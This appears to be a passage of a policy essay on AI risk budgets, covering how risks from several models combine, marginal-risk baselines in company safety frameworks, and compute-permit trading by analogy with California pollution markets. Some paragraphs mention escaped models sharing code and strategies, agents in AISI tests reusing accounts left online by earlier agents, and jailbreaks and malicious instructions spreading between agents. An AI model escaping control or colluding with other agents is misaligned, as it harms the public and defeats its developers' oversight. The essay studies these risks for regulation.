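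The drawback is that each share depends on what everyone else releases. If another company released C, a third model equivalent to A and B in the original example, every share would fall from 2 points to 1⅓. A's developer would then be using a third less of its budget without making its model any safer. If B and C later disappeared, A's share would rise to 4 points, which might put its developer over the limit. The regulator would also need a risk estimate for every combination of models, or 1,023 estimates for ten models.

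### Dangerous only together

Some models are complements, meaning each makes the other more dangerous. An extreme case would be Ball and Ramakrishnan's pair of a capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has it. If neither model alone gave an attacker any chance of success but the two together gave a 4% chance, separate tests would find no risk in either.

The table compares substitutes and complements with two models whose risks simply add up. All figures are percentage points.

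| | Substitutes | Risks that add up | Complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B alone | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reduction from withdrawing either one | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley share of each | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The Shapley shares are the same in every column, although withdrawing one model removes none of the risk when the models are substitutes and all of it when they are complements. A regulator could use the shares to charge developers for the total risk, but they would be a poor guide to which model to restrict.

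Williams and colleagues think risks are especially likely to compound when models act against their developers' wishes. Several escaped models might amplify each other's harmful behaviour, or exchange code and strategies. In AISI's July tests, agents reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online, though this fell well short of an alliance between different companies' models.

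### The same flaw in many models

Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each carry a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, and say that having both could double the probability. If the events are independent, the combined chance is 1.99%, very close to the 2% given by adding. But if both models would escape under exactly the same conditions, the combined chance is still 1%.

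Whether shared flaws raise or lower the risk depends on what the budget is meant to limit. If 100 banks each use an AI agent with a 1% chance a year of a failure costing $10 million, the expected total loss is $10 million a year, whether or not the failures are connected. If the failures are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one in a given year, but less than a one in ten million chance of ten or more. If all the agents share a flaw and fail together, there is only a 1% chance of any failure, but the total loss would be $1 billion.

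A budget for expected losses could leave out the shared flaw, but one meant to prevent a banking crisis would have to account for it. For an irreversible takeover, where a single failure is enough, shared flaws make the total risk lower than the sum of the separate risks. Three companies at the AI Futures Project's ceiling of 1% a month would have a combined monthly risk of almost 3% if their failures were independent and 1% if they always failed together. The lower figure offers limited reassurance, because assessors who overlooked the flaw at one company would probably overlook it at all three.

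*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that agents built on the same model have a failure correlation near one, so a bank that runs many of them deserves no credit for diversification. The paper recommends separate limits for each agent and for the whole fleet, because coordinated agents can endanger the bank even when each stays within its own limit. It also recommends that banks keep records of the prompts, tools and data that agents share, since changing any of these can affect them all.

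Models from different developers can have weaknesses in common too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which looks at AI from an insurer's point of view, lists several:

- poisoned data that gets into every developer's training process;
- jailbreaks that work on many models;
- malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another;
- flaws in software standards that almost everyone has adopted, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools.

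The paper notes that large providers maintain several families of models with different failure modes, which gives some protection, and that withdrawing a widely used model can change the risks many businesses face at once. A tally of compute includes none of this, and testing models one at a time would miss much of it.

### Choosing a baseline

Many developers assess only a model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a baseline, instead of estimating total risk. Williams and colleagues consider this sensible in general, because catastrophes are rare and nobody has good data on their absolute probability. The baseline might be human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model.

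*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours measuring marginal risk, the increase in risk due to AI, mainly for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, rather than dangers it creates, such as a rogue AI. It says this increase should be measured in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes two baselines that developers often leave unclear. A pre-AI baseline assumes a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. In the 4% example, A and B each add 4 points to the pre-AI baseline, but whichever is released second adds nothing to the post-AI baseline.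 The paper warns that with post-AI baselines, every new model may look safe enough while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

Older industries use marginal risk more cautiously. European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. The nearest precedent they find is research on viruses. The added risk of such research may seem fairly low if other laboratories already work with the same virus, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

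### What AI companies' policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors.

| Company | Comparison in its framework, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
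| OpenAI | Might lower its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | Might lower security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Treats a model as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
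| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and after consulting the government. Anthropic adopted the broader clause in October 2024. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not mention competitors' models in this way, but both companies added the idea in 2025.

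Meta's test comes closest to the 4% example. If A or B were unavailable, the attack could still happen with the other model, so neither would count as critical. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Meta's reasoning that its approach avoids overstating risk merely because a model has a particular capability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets more conditions for weakening safeguards in response to a rival's release. The company must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a model, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to support this claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

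Some of these policies have since changed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite dropped its commitment to pause and turned some demanding security measures into industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and it promised to match a competitor's safeguards if those were more effective and cost about the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

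In May 2026 OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework after the Hugging Face breach, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so it is uncertain whether the clause on marginal risk will survive. Google DeepMind had already deleted a broader sentence in September 2025, saying that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on others adopting similar ones.

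Williams and colleagues think the EU's code of practice allows a company to compare its models with open ones when it decides on security measures, but they find it less clear whether the code allows this for other safeguards.

### Ten releases of 0.2 points

Suppose a policy allows any release that adds no more than 0.25 percentage points of risk to what is already available. Ten releases that each add 0.2 points would all pass, and together they would add 2 points, eight times the limit. A company could also take an upgrade that adds 0.6 points, which would fail as a single release, and split it into three releases of 0.2 points that would each pass.

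The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". The forum, an industry body whose members include all six companies in the table, also warns that an irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a risky model.

The 2-point total is correct even if some of the ten models are substitutes or complements. For three models, the increases in order of release are

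v(A) + [v(A and B) − v(A)] + [v(A, B and C) − v(A and B)] = v(A, B and C)

The middle terms cancel, leaving the total. This holds for any number of models. Accurate marginal assessments can therefore still allow a dangerous total if assessors apply the limit to each increase separately and never add the increases up.

Adding up the separate risk estimates would work only if each assessor started from where the last one finished. If one company compared its model with the technology of 2023, another with a rival's model and a third with its own previous version, the sum would not equal the total increase in risk. Estimation errors would also accumulate. If each of the ten releases added 0.3 points of risk but assessors estimated 0.2, the true total would be 3 points instead of the estimated 2.

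### What one company's restraint achieves

Anthropic and OpenAI defend comparisons with competitors by arguing that strict safeguards may do little good when an equally capable model lacks them. Someone Anthropic turns away could use the other model. Safeguards also cost money, and Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computation. According to GovAI, Anthropic argues that matching commitments matter because falling behind less careful companies would be bad for safety.

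This defence is good when anyone can download the other model, since no developer or regulator can take it back. Open models have trailed closed ones by only a few months, so companies will often be able to use this defence for their older models. It is weaker when the other model is offered only through a closed service, whose safeguards could still improve.

Suppose A and B are both closed services without safeguards, one attack is attempted each year, and a successful attack would cost the public $1 billion. The 4% risk then amounts to $40 million of expected harm a year. If safeguards cost each company $10 million a year, neither company can prevent any harm by adding them alone, but together they could prevent $40 million of expected harm for $20 million. Each company would correctly conclude from its marginal assessment that it should do nothing, yet a regulator that required both to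 act would make the public better off.

Williams and colleagues fear that comparisons with competitors let the least responsible company set the standard for the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would stop it from becoming the least responsible, but would still let it weaken its protections almost to the rival's level. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also raises the possibility that companies will count the models they expect from competitors as well as those already released, so that each could behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

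The GovAI review compares this reasoning with a legal argument about asbestos. A worker works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could claim that the worker would have become ill anyway because the other four gave no protection. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable, and they might do the same to an AI company that had recognised a danger and then weakened its safeguards.

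A company would also have trouble finding out how capable a rival's model was, whether the rival's safeguards were really weaker, and how relaxing its own safeguards would affect total risk. Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had passed a danger threshold when it released the model with stricter protections. A company would know less about a competitor's model than about its own, particularly if the competitor kept its safeguards secret.

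### The baseline a budget would need

A budget needs a baseline that is the same for every developer and does not change when someone releases a model. Carbon budgets work this way. When a country emits a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, the world's remaining budget falls by the same amount, and the baseline is not reset to the new concentration in the air.

For AI, this means something like the pre-AI baseline. If the limit were 2 points above it and models that people had already downloaded accounted for 1.5, only 0.5 would be left for new ones. New developers might think it unfair that other companies' decisions left them less room. A post-AI baseline would give them the full 2 points, but the total could then reach 3.5 points above the pre-AI baseline.

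The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed historical standard could hold back careful companies while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that it ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. A regulator could account for those changes by comparing today's world with an imagined one that had today's criminals and defences but only the AI models of 2023. A new terrorist group or better hospital security would then affect both sides of the comparison. This comparison would be harder to make because nobody can observe the imagined world, and it would not help careful companies whose competitors had weaker safeguards.

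Marginal risk would still be useful for individual decisions, such as which of two complementary models to restrict. But someone would also have to track the total risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists measuring risk in a way that captures how it accumulates across the industry as an unsolved problem. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports on its overall risk. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the reports' key aim is to be candid even about models that pose a serious risk but add little to what others have already released. Even if every developer published such a report, a regulator would need access to all the models to work out where their risks overlapped and which were dangerous together.

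## What trading, budgets and flat duties do when units are unequal

Unequal units would be a problem even if the risks of separate models simply added up. Suppose two developers, A and B, each hold 100 compute permits, and each permit covers one unit of compute. A's models cause an expected harm of 1 per unit and B's cause 5, so the total expected harm is 100 × 1 + 100 × 5 = 600.

### One sale at three exchange rates

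If B buys 50 of A's permits, the two firms still use 200 units between them and stay within the cap. But harm rises by a third, from 600 to 800 (50 × 1 + 150 × 5), because permits trade one for one even though each unit does five times as much harm at B as at A.

A trading ratio can prevent this. At the correct ratio of five to one, A's 50 permits let B run 10 more units, and harm stays at 600. If the regulator wrongly believes B is only twice as dangerous as A, the same 50 permits let B run 25 more units, and harm rises to 675.

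| Trade | A's units | B's units | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| A sells 50 permits, one to one | 50 | 150 | 800 |
| A sells 50 permits, five to one | 50 | 110 | 600 |
| A sells 50 permits, two to one | 50 | 125 | 675 |
| B sells 50 permits, one to one | 150 | 50 | 400 |

Even the mistaken ratio prevents more than half of the increase that one-to-one trading would cause. Exaggerating the difference can also increase harm, because the ratio applies when B sells as well as when it buys. At ten to one, A's 50 permits would let B run only 5 more units, and harm would fall to 575. But if B sold 10 permits, A could run 100 more units, and harm would rise to 200 × 1 + 90 × 5 = 650.

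A regulator therefore can't pick a single cautious ratio without knowing who will buy. It could set two ratios. B would need ten of A's permits for each extra unit, while A would get only two extra units for each permit it bought from B. Harm would then fall whichever way the permits moved, but the gap between the two ratios would discourage trading.

Regulators could correct a bad ratio later, but the delay might cause large losses. In *The Costs of Creating Environmental Markets*, Pappas and Flatt (2019) point out that markets find prices by trial and error and misallocate goods while they do so. They call these losses "adjustment failure costs" and argue that they can outweigh the gains from a market when goods are not interchangeable or the damage is irreparable. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would do irreparable damage.

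### A flat charge and a shared budget

Suppose the government replaces the permits with a flat duty of 2 per unit of compute, with harm measured in the same money. At 100 units each, A pays 200 for harm of 100, while B pays 200 for harm of 500. A will give up uses worth between 1 and 2 per unit, even though they would have done more good than harm. B will continue with uses worth between 2 and 5 per unit, which do more harm than good.

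If both firms kept using 100 units, raising the charge to 3 would bring in 600, which equals the total harm. But it would overcharge A by 2 per unit and undercharge B by the same amount. To charge A 1 and B 5, the government would need the same risk estimates that it would need to set risk weights.

A duty to devote a fixed share of compute to safety has a similar flaw. Suppose each firm must devote 10 units of compute to safety work, and every 10 units cut a firm's remaining harm by a fifth. A's work prevents 20 units of harm and B's prevents 100, for a total of 120. Devoting all 20 units of compute to B's models would prevent 100 and then 80, for a total of 180. One advantage of flat duties over permits is that A can't sell B the right to do more harm.

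A shared compute budget leaves the outcome even more open. Suppose a country allows 200 units in total and lets developers compete for them. If B uses b units and A uses the rest, total harm is

H = 1 × (200 − b) + 5 × b = 200 + 4b

Total harm is 200 if A uses the whole budget and 1,000 if B does. A government that wanted to guarantee harm of no more than 600 would have to assume that B would use every unit, and so allow only 120. If A used them all instead, harm would be 120, and the country would have given up another 480 units that A could have run within the limit.

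### Who would buy the permits

As the last row of the table shows, one-to-one trading can also reduce harm. For any number of developers, the change in total harm is

ΔH = d₁Δe₁ + d₂Δe₂ + … + dₙΔeₙ

where Δeᵢ is the number of permits that developer i buys, or minus the number it sells. Purchases and sales cancel out, so harm rises only if the permits go, on average, to developers with a higher d than the sellers.

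*Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?* (Hernandez-Cortes and Meng, 2020) uses a diagram of two factories to show why it is hard to predict whether a poor district will gain more or less from permit trading than its richer neighbour. Permits go to the factory with the higher cost of cutting emissions. The poor district gains less if that factory is upwind of it, and more if the other one is. Regulators rarely know a factory's costs in enough detail to predict which will happen. Nobody has yet run a market in compute permits, so predictions about its effects on AI risk rest on argument alone.

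One argument is that the riskier developer will outbid the safer one because safeguards use up compute. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring needs about 20% more computation. Suppose customers pay 12 for what B, the riskier developer, can produce with one unit of compute, and A needs 1.2 units to produce the same thing because it monitors its models. Each unit then earns B 12 and A 10, so B will outbid A for any permit priced between 10 and 12. The permits would also make monitoring less attractive than before, because A would need a fifth more of them. The most capable models may also be the most profitable and the most dangerous, and a company determined to overtake its rivals might pay almost anything for compute.

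The opposite argument is that safer firms can pay more. A security team may cost about the same at a small developer as at a large one. If it costs 1,000 a year, it adds 10 per unit for a firm that runs 100 units, but only 1 for a firm that runs 1,000. Banks and hospitals may also pay extra for a model they trust. If they would pay A 15 for the output that earns B 12, a unit is worth 12.50 to A, which can then outbid B despite the cost of its monitoring. A careless firm might also lose customers after an accident or find it harder to borrow.

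The second argument depends on whom the safeguards protect. A hospital will pay to keep its patients' records private, but it has little reason to pay for a filter that stops a stranger from making a weapon. Developers with reliable models should therefore earn more from customers and buy more permits, but their models need not be hard to misuse. A rich developer can afford better safeguards, but it may need them because its models are more dangerous. It seems unwise for a regulator to count on trading to move permits towards either safer or more dangerous developers.

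A trade that increases harm can still be worthwhile. Moving a permit from A to B adds 4 units of harm, so society still gains if the permit is worth at least 4 more to B than to A. But this comparison requires putting a price on harm, and the people harmed would not usually share in the profit.

### Old cars and oil refineries

Critics say a pollution market in Los Angeles moved harm to places where it was worse. The local air quality agency's Rule 1610 let companies buy and scrap old cars for credits, which they could use instead of cutting their own emissions of volatile organic compounds. Scrapping a dirty car could be much cheaper than refitting a refinery.

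Salzman and Ruhl report that the programme retired more than 17,000 cars. Environmental justice groups complained that four refineries, close together and near two Latino communities, carried out most of the trades. They said the cars had spread their fumes over 12,000 square miles, while the refineries concentrated theirs on 20. Critics also said the refineries' vapours were more carcinogenic than the cars'. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Cap and Evade* describes the main buyers as four marine terminals, in neighbourhoods where minorities made up 65% of the population, and says the trades created pollution hot spots.

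A company could cause this kind of harm without increasing its emissions, by using credits to avoid a cut it would otherwise have made. CARB (2024), the agency that runs California's carbon market, similarly told an advisory committee on environmental justice in its slides that the remaining concern is less about absolute hot spots than about improvements in air quality that people missed out on. The same could happen with AI if a developer bought permits instead of improving its safeguards. Its models would then be more dangerous than they would have been without the market, even though they were no more dangerous than before.

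The credits for scrapping old cars were also doubtful. The local agency's amended *Rule 1610* (South Coast AQMD, 2019) values them by assuming that the cars have, on average, at least three years of use left. If an owner would have scrapped a car after six months anyway, five-sixths of a three-year credit is for pollution that would never have occurred.

Permits for compute could have the same weakness. Suppose A holds 100 permits but never intended to use more than 60. Without trading, harm is 60 from A plus 500 from B, or 560. If A sells its 40 spare permits to B one to one, A gives up no compute, and harm rises to 60 + 700, or 760. Even the correct ratio of five to one would raise harm from 560 to 600, because B would use permits that would otherwise have gone unused.

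Checking the cars was difficult too. The EPA refused to add Rule 1610 to the state's official clean-air plan (*Disapproval of California Air Plan Revisions, South Coast Air Quality Management District*, 2016). It objected that companies did not have to keep records showing that cars had reached the scrapyard under their own power, and that the requirement to destroy the engines was not enforceable enough. The local agency could still apply the rule. Old cars are fairly simple to inspect compared with an AI developer's safeguards.

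### Poor districts under California's carbon market

A permit market for greenhouse gases can also cause local pollution hot spots, even though carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is released. Factories often release fine particles and nitrogen oxides along with it, so a factory that buys carbon permits may keep polluting its neighbourhood. This concern helped delay California's market, which began in 2013, and nearly stopped its renewal in 2017.

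Hernandez-Cortes and Meng tested the fear in three steps. They first compared 106 industrial facilities in the market with 226 outside it, from 2008 to 2017, leaving out power stations and refineries because other climate rules also covered them. Only facilities with large emissions had to join the market, so the two groups were already on different trends before it began. The researchers therefore looked for a change in the difference between those trends after 2013. They then used a weather model to follow the pollution from each regulated facility, calculating more than two million paths. Finally, they compared the pollution reaching disadvantaged postcodes with that reaching the rest.

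Between 2012 and 2017, the programme cut greenhouse gas emissions from these facilities by an estimated 9% a year, fine particles by 5% and nitrogen oxides by 3%. The pollution gap between disadvantaged postcodes and others had been widening before 2013. It then narrowed by 7% a year for fine particles and 10% for nitrogen oxides, returning to roughly its 2008 level by 2017. The gap narrowed most in the Central Valley but widened in a few parts of Los Angeles County.

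This is good but limited evidence that carbon trading need not make local inequality worse. The facilities produced only 5% of the state's reported greenhouse gas emissions, although including the others did not change the main findings. The change of trend in 2013 is statistically clear for particles and borderline for nitrogen oxides, but the narrowing afterwards, taken alone, could be due to chance.

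The study's main estimates also assume that every regulated facility cut its emissions by the same percentage. A further check lets the percentage vary with the facility's size but not with who lives downwind. If a factory beside a poor district bought permits and cut nothing, the method would therefore credit it with the average cut. This makes the study better evidence of the programme's overall effect than of where the permits went. The study also can't show whether residents would have been better off if every factory had made equal cuts, because it compares the results with 2012 emissions and not with another policy.

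Other research is mixed. A 2018 study described in the Greenlining Institute's *The Biggest Fight Over Cap and Trade Isn't About What You Think* found that pollution had risen in poor and non-white neighbourhoods near smokestacks during the market's first three years. Its lead author, Lara Cushing, said it did not show that the market was responsible. The economy was growing, and gas plants were running more after a nuclear power station closed. *California's GHG Cap-and-Trade Program and the Equity of Air Toxic Releases* (2024) compared the outcome with an estimate of what would have happened without the market, and found that minority communities' exposure to toxic pollution from the regulated facilities had fallen in relative terms. A state report covered in Inside Climate News' *Why Do Environmental Justice Advocates Oppose Carbon Markets?* concluded that disadvantaged communities had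 benefited most from the emissions cuts, though large disparities remained.

CalEPA's *Environmental Justice Options in California's Cap and Trade Program* (2025) notes that decades of rules aimed directly at local air pollution have not removed those disparities either. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng think their favourable result depended on where California's factories and poor districts are, and warn that a market elsewhere could widen the gap. They recommend combining markets with policies that deal with local pollution directly.

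Most evidence from California suggests that the worst fears about trading have not come true, which should somewhat reassure an AI regulator. But California's total cap was falling, so most places could gain at once. If a compute cap stayed level or rose, any increase in harm where the buyers operate would be much harder to offset.

### Banning transfers and drawing zones

The simplest protection is to forbid the trades most likely to do damage. Salzman and Ruhl report that both Congress and the EPA rejected trading in toxic substances, and that opponents of Rule 1610 wanted to ban trades by companies near hot spots. A regulator of AI could forbid developers to sell permits to anyone with a higher level of risk than their own. B could then sell to A but not buy from A, so harm could not rise above 600.

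Such a ban requires the regulator only to rank developers, which is easier than estimating a ratio. But it blocks some valuable trades. If B could earn 20 from a unit that earned A only 5, the ban would prevent a gain of 15 to avoid harm of 4. It would also make the first distribution of permits much more important, since B could never add to a small allocation by buying permits. And B might get round the ban by paying A to train a model under A's permits, then taking the finished model. To prevent this, the regulator would have to check who would use each model as well as who trained it.

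Zones allow trading only between similar developers. Suppose C is as safe as A, D is as dangerous as B, and all four hold 100 permits. If A may trade only with C, and B only with D, total harm stays at 1,200 however many permits they trade. But each firm has only one possible partner, so if C doesn't want to sell, A can't buy. The regulator could widen the zones to bring in more traders, but then trading could increase harm. If a zone included developers whose harm ranged from 4 to 6 per unit, moving 50 permits from the safest to the most dangerous would raise total harm by 100.

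A developer might also leave its zone by changing how it releases its model. If A bought permits from C and then published its model's weights, it would be using permits from the safe zone for something far riskier. Salzman and Ruhl observe that regulators can redraw a faulty boundary, but must first notice the fault and then avoid creating another. In their example of habitat trading, land developers in an expensive area can buy cheap land elsewhere for conservation, and much of the expensive area's habitat may be gone before prices adjust.

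### A limit for each holder

Instead of judging every pair of traders, a regulator could limit how many permits anyone may hold. If B may buy no more than L permits from A, total harm can't exceed

600 + 4L

so a limit of 10 would hold it to 640. The Diffusion Rule's country quotas worked in a similar way. In pollution markets, the equivalent is a cap on each factory within the cap for the whole industry. Resources for the Future's *How Would Facility-Specific Emissions Caps Affect the California Carbon Market?* studies this idea, and finds that industrial emissions in disadvantaged communities had already fallen overall as quickly as elsewhere, and often more quickly. If so, caps on individual factories would have had less to correct than many campaigners expected.

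The regulator can set a uniform limit without knowing which developer is more dangerous, but the limit also restricts the safer one. If A could have bought 50 permits from B, harm would have fallen to 400, but with a limit of 10 permits it would fall only to 560. The limit would also keep a small, careful developer from growing into a large one, unless the regulator raised that developer's limit, which would require assessing its risk after all.

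### Minimum safeguards before a permit counts

A regulator could also require every developer to meet a minimum standard before using any permits. Suppose B has to reduce its harm from 5 per unit to 3. Before trading, total harm falls from 600 to 400. If B then buys 50 permits one to one, the total rises only to 500. Even if B bought all of A's permits, the total would be 600, the same as in the original example before trading. The standard does more here than a perfect trading ratio, because it lowers the harm from compute that B already uses.

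Rule 1610 had a minimum of this kind. South Coast AQMD's *Amend Rule 1610* (1997) proposed clearer wording to confirm that companies had to meet federal technology standards for toxic air pollutants without using scrapped-car credits. The critics were not satisfied, which suggests that a minimum can leave a lot of harm in place if it is too low or covers too few things.

The main expense falls on developers whose models would have done little harm without the safeguards. A small company with a weak model might have to pay for the same tests and security as a leading developer does, and might give up. With one-to-one permits, B would gain nothing from reducing its harm below 3, although A shows that 1 is possible. The regulator would also have to keep checking each developer's safeguards after accepting the permits.

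### Approving trades one at a time

If no general rule is good enough, officials can examine each trade. They could let B buy 50 permits from A on condition that B used them for a hospital service with expected harm of 1 per unit. Total expected harm would stay at 600, because the extra compute would be no more dangerous with B than with A. A ban would have stopped this sale, and a five-to-one ratio would have allowed B only 10 units.

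Salzman and Ruhl think some check of this sort is necessary when a crude unit and a wide market would otherwise let harmful trades through. They suggest relying less on approving trades beforehand and more on reviewing them afterwards. Later review lets officials see what happened, but it suits AI only where a mistake can be reversed, as with an online service that officials can suspend.

Each review also takes time and expert staff. A developer could lose months waiting for compute, and others might stop trying to trade. Reviews leave room for favouritism too, and Salzman and Ruhl warn that agencies, as well as traders, may have an institutional bias towards allowing trades between unequal things. To decide well, officials would need to study the buyer's models, customers and safeguards, and they could then put conditions on the buyer whether or not it bought a permit.
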